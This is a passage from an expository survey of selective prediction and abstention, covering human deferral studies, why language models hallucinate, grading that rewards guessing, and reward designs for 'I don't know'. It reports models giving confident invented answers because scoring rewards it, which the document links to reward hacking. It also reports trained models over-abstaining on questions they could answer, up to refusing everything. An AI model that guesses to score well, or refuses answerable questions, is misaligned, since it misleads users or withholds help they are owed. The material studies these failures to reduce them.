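The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not, but the trial showed that the new system was not worse by more than its margin of 20%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. If the other 10% went to two, the average number of readings per scan would fall from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a similar figure for the trial, a 44.2% fall in workload.

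At least one radiologist read every scan in this trial, so the model never decided a case alone and its coverage was zero. With CoDoC or decision referral, most scans would have had no human reader. The Swedish result therefore supports using a model to decide how much human attention a case receives, but the trial did not test whether a model can safely replace human readers. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of pointing out suspicious areas.

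### How people respond to a deferred case

People who know that a model has deferred may work differently. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Their system asks a person to check a photograph for animals only when the model's score is in an uncertain range. They set it to defer 1% of images, which would cut human work from about 302 hours a month to 3.

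In one study, researchers showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 online participants and varied the accompanying message. With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When the message said only that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

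The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same images. The experimenters had chosen the images so that the model was right on half of them. Seeing the prediction without a notice of deferral lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the images the model got wrong, where they were already close to chance, and raised it by only 5.1 points on the images the model got right. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

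It did not hold in a later study of doctors and other clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 of them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Such a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician decided three cases alone and then six with a model that gave a separate prediction for each condition. A random half saw all the predictions. For the others, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions on which it would defer:

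| | Clinician alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this, or the conditions the model did predict may have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly.

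The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians always did the cases without the model first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison with working alone. However, the system used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold, which no real rejector can do.

These reactions undermine the deferral rule, because developers usually estimate the expert's chance of being right from answers given without a model involved. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group of wildlife images. People scored 58.4% without a message, so the system would keep the images, even though people told of the deferral would have scored 61.9%. In the clinical study, the system would instead defer when it should not. A model that is right 58% of the time would defer to clinicians whose recorded accuracy is 62%, but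 their decisions on the deferred cases would be right only 55% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the developer would expect 40 fewer errors and get 30 more.

The expert's accuracy therefore depends partly on the rejector and its message, even if the expert's skill never changes. A developer can measure this accuracy by running the system in a trial, recording the decisions on deferred cases and leaving out the message for a random share of them. Counting different types of error separately is also useful. In the clinical study, overall accuracy alone would not have shown that missed treatments rose by about a third.

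## Why language models guess, and teaching them "I don't know" by example

A chatbot usually has nobody to defer to, so when a user asks for an obscure date, it can only answer or abstain. Language models often answer even when they have little idea, and a plausible but false answer is usually called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this behaviour in two steps. Pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, makes some errors unavoidable. The tests that developers then use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score.

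### Errors that pretraining leaves

Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn how to spell a word from other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If the date appears nowhere in the training text, the model can only spread its probability over the whole year, and any date it states is almost certainly wrong. It could write "I don't know", but pretraining rewards matching the text, so the model gives that answer only about as often as it appears there.

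Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear exactly once, an idea they take from Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such models rarely get capital cities wrong because the text repeats them so often.

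A more general result compares writing statements with checking them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a checker if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ,

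where |V| is the number of valid responses and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A model that misjudges 15% of the statements will therefore make errors in at least 30% of what it writes, less the two corrections. For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so the first correction is only about half a percentage point. The second is small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss.

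Later training can break this calibration, so the bound doesn't mean that models must always hallucinate. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums and responds "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is inevitable, by proving that for any list of models a computer could generate, one can define a set of correct answers on which every model fails at least once. But the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model can still abstain, as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of its 2025 paper.

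### Grading that rewards a guess

Under Chow's rule, a model should always guess if errors carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real users on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair response with some invented facts might score 5 or 6.

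If a model has a 1% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, guessing produces about 10 correct answers and 990 errors. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right, is still higher than if it had abstained. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

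| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. With an error penalty of just 0.1, GPT-5-mini would rank first. When both models were told in the question to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it abstained more.

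Judging models only by accuracy also discourages methods that prevent errors. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. It lost about 0.23 correct answers for each error avoided, compared with 1.1 if the model had abstained at random. The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

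### Stating a confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 is to add a confidence target to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is Chow's rule in reverse, with the threshold chosen first, so targets of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which is a slip.)

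Penalties for wrong answers are common in school exams, and researchers had already used them to study hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question, including in the benchmarks that developers already care about. A separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent test still rewards guessing.

Stating the penalty also makes the comparison fairer. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, whether it should answer or abstain depends on the penalty, so it needs that information. With a stated confidence target, one model can do best at every target by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that target. The 2025 paper calls this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across targets.

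Users rarely state a target, however, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model also needs an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

Some grading now penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They consider its 50% confidence threshold for answering better than the usual zero, but that threshold is the same for every question, whether a mistake would be trivial or dangerous.

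### What the scoring argument leaves unexplained

The argument shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under common grading schemes, but it doesn't measure how much guessing those schemes cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the lack of any reward for abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model has about equally little relevant information in both cases, but the honest answer is different.

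Accuracy grading also doesn't explain why models sound so sure, since "Probably 1912, but I'm not certain" would normally earn the same point as "1912". The confident tone may come from human raters. Mohsin and colleagues report that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models, which developers train to predict raters' judgments, inherit this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats raters' preferences as a separate explanation from scoring and cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not stop reward models from favoring the answers raters prefer.

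### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no definite answer, and others have one that a particular model doesn't know. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a dog, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. Every model should abstain or ask for the weight, so a developer can label the question once for all models. If a user asks for a little-known person's birthday, the right response depends on whether the model knows it, and may change if the model learns more or gets a search tool.

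Strictly speaking, the scoring argument applies only to questions that have an answer, because its proof assumes some answer would earn the point. If no answer can, guessing and abstaining both score zero. But if a model is uncertain whether an answer exists, guessing still has the higher expected score.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They grouped the unanswerable questions into six kinds:

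| Kind | Why the model should abstain | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the current champion? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Are cats better than dogs? |
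| Underspecified context | A necessary detail is missing | The dog's dose, without its weight |
| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things | How many people live in Springfield? |

Stale questions are the exception in this list, since a model with newer information could answer them.

Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question from ordinary mathematics and science test problems. "Ana has 12 apples and eats 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

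Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Within the Llama family, model size made almost no difference between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparisons between training methods are still informative.

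Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it. Letting one of them reason for up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) instead of 512 raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

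Both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't directly test the effect of a reward. Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example responses and then on preferences between responses improved abstention for most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers then reduced abstention, as expected from the scoring argument. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning on example responses, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions.

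The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. This suggests that models already have some of the ability they need to abstain and that training could teach them to use it. A prompt listing the situations that call for abstention also helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. But doubt in the reasoning is an unreliable signal by itself, because the models also expressed it on questions they should have answered.

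### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. After training, the model answers a question and then completes the sentence "I am", which gives a confidence score.

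On factual questions from unfamiliar subject areas, this improved how well a 13-billion-parameter model ranked its answers. Average precision, which is 100% when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, was 77.3%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 74.6% compared with 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that sorts the questions without using the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions whose answers disagree most as unsure, so it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

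Later work often uses the name R-Tuning for a version that replaces the answer itself, as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use this version for comparison with their own reinforcement learning method. It has four steps:

1. Sample 256 answers from the model to each training question.
2. Mark the questions for which none of the 256 is correct.
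3. Replace the reference answer to each marked question with "I don't know", and keep the others.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce these labels.

Sampling many times finds questions that the model can only occasionally answer, but it makes the test for ignorance very strict. If each attempt at a question has a 1% chance of being correct, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts will be. The question would then keep its ordinary label, and training would push the model to answer it even though the model almost always gets it wrong.

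Fine-tuning can also make a model abstain too much. Suppose 30% of similar questions are labeled "I don't know". If the model can't distinguish these from the rest, it learns to give "I don't know" a probability of about 30% and divides the other 70% among possible answers. If the most likely answer gets 40% of that remainder, its probability is only 28%, so "I don't know" becomes the most likely response. The point at which the model abstains therefore depends on how common the label is, not on an error penalty set by the developer.

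### What the labels gained and cost

Wei and colleagues trained two small models on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on four sets. These are the averages when the models had no search results. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the correct answer as the label for every question.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
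| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Llama3.1-8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed abstention and added errors, because its labels always contain an answer. R-Tuning eliminated more than four-fifths of Qwen's wrong answers but also more than half of its correct ones, and over half of the remaining answers were wrong. It lost 0.26 correct answers for each error avoided, which is only modestly better than the 0.37 that abstaining at random would have lost.

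On CRAG itself, Qwen's coverage fell from 79% to 36%, but its selective risk fell only from 61% to 60%. Llama's average selective risk didn't fall at all. Both models had learned to abstain more often, but in these cases they were hardly any better at choosing when to abstain. With search results in the prompt, R-Tuning lowered selective risk by 6 percentage points for Qwen and 4 for Llama.

The habit of abstaining also spread to questions the model could answer. Zhang and colleagues had described refusal as a general skill that carries over to new tasks. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues' R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before training. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%, so the R-Tuned model may have both lost much of its ability to solve the problems and become more likely to abstain.

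Another method in the comparison trains the model on reasoning it wrote itself. The method selects samples that end in the correct answer or, for marked questions, in "I don't know". It kept accuracy on GSM8K at 79.5%. On the four factual sets, it lowered Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 48.4% and slightly raised its correct ones, but it did not help Llama.

### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes which questions it can answer. A model might fail 256 times to name a film's director and then learn the name from another question in the same training set. The label for the first question is still "I don't know", so training now teaches the model to withhold an answer it could give. If fine-tuning instead makes the model forget a fact, the label is still an answer, so training encourages the model to guess.

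Wei and colleagues think this is why the fixed labels did not help their reinforcement learning method. When they added the labels, the average share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6% to 23.2%. A developer could retest the model during fine-tuning and update the labels, but for 10,000 questions each update would require sampling another 2.56 million answers. Reinforcement learning already samples new answers as the model changes, so it can score an abstention by whether the model can currently answer the question.

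## Rewarding abstention with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. This favours guessing over abstaining, as accuracy grading does. A ternary reward gives separate values to correct answers, abstentions and errors, usually +1, 0 and −λ, as in Chow's rule.

### From rewards to updates

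Most of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. It compares each response's reward with those of the whole group of G responses to the same question, by calculating the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages produce larger changes.

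Suppose a model responds to a question eight times and gives one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The binary reward here is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the ternary reward uses λ = 1.

| Response | Number | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | +2.65 | +1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
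| "I don't know" | 2 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

The binary reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering incorrectly. The ternary reward encourages abstaining in this example because an abstention receives more than the group's average reward of −0.5. If five of the answers had been correct and one wrong, the average would have been +0.5 and the advantage of abstaining −0.71, so the ternary reward discourages abstaining on questions the model can usually answer.

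If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward is −1 for every response, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The ternary reward still scores abstentions higher than wrong answers, but it can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces.

### Training with a penalty of one

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues compared with R-Tuning, is GRPO with a ternary reward at λ = 1. Training on CRAG and testing on the same four question sets as before gave these averages without search results:

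| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Llama3.1-8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama3.1-8B, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama3.1-8B, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

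The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. With the ternary reward, Qwen lost 0.08 correct answers for each error it avoided, compared with 0.26 for R-Tuning, and Llama lost 0.03.

Still, 41% of the answers Qwen gave were wrong. The reward permits a selective risk that high because, with a penalty of 1, answering scores better on average than abstaining whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The risk was 26% on CRAG itself, but 52% on Natural Questions and 60% on MuSiQue, two of the other sets. Qwen would have scored higher on those two sets by never answering, so what it had learned about when to abstain transferred only partly.

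Search results helped. With them, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, and its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. The habit of abstaining did not spread to school mathematics, although it had with R-Tuning. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. The gains were smaller for Llama3.3-70B, a stronger model, whose wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% while its correct answers barely changed.

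Wei and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses collected in advance. Llama with search results then gave 51.1% wrong answers. Two more rounds of training, each on new pairs from the updated model, reduced this to 31.7%, but another round raised it to 42.8%. These results suggest that fresh responses matter, although collecting them occasionally was not a reliable substitute for collecting them throughout training.

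The choice of grader also affects how often a model abstains. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that graded the answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a program can mark correct answers wrong because of their wording. If a model is right 70% of the time but the grader accepts only 60% of its correct answers, its measured accuracy is 42%, and at λ = 1 abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering.

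### Changing what an abstention earns

Some developers fix the penalty for an error at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining instead. With scores of +1, a and −1, the confidence threshold is (1 + a)/2, which corresponds to an error penalty of λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a). Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, using Llama3.1-8B with search results:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
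|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but they judge the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which sets the penalty for a mistake at 1 point. With a penalty of 3 points, the three models score −23.0, −1.6 and +3.1 per 100 questions, and the model trained with the highest reward for abstaining scores best.

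*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. Each cell gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
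| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large to be chance, and Qwen had no comparable jump. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions and Qwen on 67.5%, so a reward that makes one model cautious can make a weaker one abstain on most questions.

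The opposite problem appeared on MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers. Granite abstained on 0.03% of these before training and on none afterwards. At the initial rate, only about one group of eight responses in 400 contains an abstention, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on labels, a random 30% of which were "I don't know". Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning raised abstention to 39%, but compared with reinforcement learning alone, correct answers fell from 66% to 35% and wrong ones from 34% to 26%. The model lost almost four correct answers for each error it avoided, whereas abstaining at random would have lost about two.

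### Penalties stated only in the prompt

Training would be unnecessary if a model adjusted its behaviour when told the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 leading models of 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K, the medical exam set MedQA and the graduate-level science set GPQA. The prompt offered "I don't know" as a response, gave the points for each outcome and told the model to maximise its expected score. The penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a fifth version of the prompt mentioned no penalty.

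On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. On MedQA, the 11 models never abstained in about 70,000 responses across the five versions, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100 points per mistake, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses an average of 5 points per question. On one GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the wording was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response, then gave a wrong number.

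GPQA was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases were far too small, because at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when it is 99% confident, and no model got more than about three-quarters of the questions right. Kalai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models.

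### Training a model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then included the penalty in the reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each value of λ. They first tried it with Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about five to seven people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth.

With λ = 0, the model solved 84% of the puzzles and got the other 16% wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got only 3% wrong. With λ = 10, more than 99% of its answers were right. The models trained with penalties from 1 to 10 abstained on 5% to 15% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. Some of this abstention was excessive, as when the λ = 10 model abstained in 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved every time.

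The next test used the two hardest levels of MATH and a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes almost half of the errors and loses only 0.17 correct answers for each error removed. Raising it from 1 to 10 removes more than half of the remaining errors, but loses about 7 correct answers for each.

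Surprisingly, the model trained with a given penalty does not always score highest at that penalty. By the averages in the table, the λ = 1 model scores highest when the penalty for an error is 1, 2 or 5 points, although at 5 its lead is less than one point per 100 problems. The λ = 10 model is clearly best when the penalty is 10. A developer could therefore cover this range almost as well with these two models as with all four.

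To see whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how often the λ = 0 model answered those problems correctly. The λ = 0 model was right 88% of the time across all 2,538 test problems, but only 34% of the time on the 154 where the λ = 1 model usually abstained. It was right 75% of the time on the 878 where the λ = 10 model usually abstained. That is below the 91% threshold, so abstaining on them was better on average, but it gave up many correct answers.

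Medical questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, where it was right only half the time without a penalty. They also tested it on MedQA, which was not used in training and has much longer questions.

| λ | MedMCQA: coverage | Selective risk | MedQA: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 47.5% |
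| 1 | 53.8% | 40.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% |

At λ = 10, the model abstained on more than 99% of both sets. The similar results on MedQA show that the behaviour carried over to a new style of question. But when the penalty is high, a model with little knowledge can answer few questions, however well it selects them. On MedMCQA, the λ = 5 model lost 0.89 correct answers for each error it avoided, not much better than the 1.0 it would have lost by abstaining at random.

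Training and storing several models is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single one for every penalty. For each MATH problem, they drew λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for the separate models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values. A model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as it would with that fixed penalty. Training can therefore raise the reward a lot before the model learns to use the stated penalty, and here progress mostly stopped at that point.

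### Using abstentions to route questions

An abstention can also tell a system to try another model, which turns abstaining into deferring. Mohamadi and colleagues built a cascade that gives each problem to the λ = 10 model first. If that model abstains, the problem goes to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0. These are the results on MATH:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Model calls per problem |
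|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 model alone | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| λ = 1 model alone | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Cascade, stopping after λ = 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| Full cascade | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |
| Most common of 16 answers, λ = 0 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 16 |

The full cascade does nearly as well as taking the most common of 16 answers, with a tenth of the model calls. Its last stage adds 1.4 points of correct answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones, so it's worthwhile only if the error penalty is below about 0.46. Without that stage, the cascade is only slightly better than the λ = 1 model alone, and it does worse if the penalty is above about 1.5.

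Asking the same model again is simpler and worked better on the logic puzzles. When the λ = 1 model could try each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and wrong ones from 3% to 7%. Both figures are better than the λ = 0 model's, and the extra answers were worth having at any penalty below 3.75. But repeated attempts also make the model less cautious, because a model that answers a question in only 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of answering at least once in 64.

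### How training can end in universal abstention

In the puzzle experiments, the λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores zero. It could have done better, since the λ = 10 model would score 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses how such a collapse can happen. For the learners it studies, three conditions must hold together:

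1. Answering every question loses points on average.
2. The decision to answer depends on adjustable numbers that all questions share, so training on one question also affects the others. The signal that separates easy questions from hard ones can shift the decision only by a limited amount.
3. Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

The 1,000 cases from the earlier example show how the first two work together. At λ = 9, the threshold is 90%, so the best policy is to answer only the 500 easiest cases. Those answers earn 0.5 points each on average, or 250 in total. Answers lose an average of 2 points each in the middle group and 5 in the hardest group, so answering all 1,000 cases scores 250 − 600 − 1,000 = −1,350. If each case had its own adjustable number, training would still approach the best policy. When all cases share one number, the losses outweigh the gains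 and training lowers the chance of answering everywhere. The average reward then rises from −1.35 per case towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on a training chart even though the model is also ceasing to answer questions it usually gets right.

The usual pull towards the starting model comes from a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One might expect it to prevent the collapse. To see why it doesn't, let s be the probability of answering, set by a score v through the sigmoid function s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If m is the average score for answering, the expected reward is s·m. The combined push on v from the reward and the KL penalty is

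s(1 − s) · [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting score and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 attempts. As the model stops answering, the pull back towards its old behaviour fades along with the reward signal.

The penalty is also small. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, a model that never answers has a divergence of ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 from it. With β = 0.01, a typical setting, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while answering everything loses 1.35 points per question in the example. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would work better, because it would grow without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero, but this is not usual practice.

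The paper's experiments reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with λ = 4.5. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the training questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. The median stayed at 100% in a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, so training on the hard questions had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

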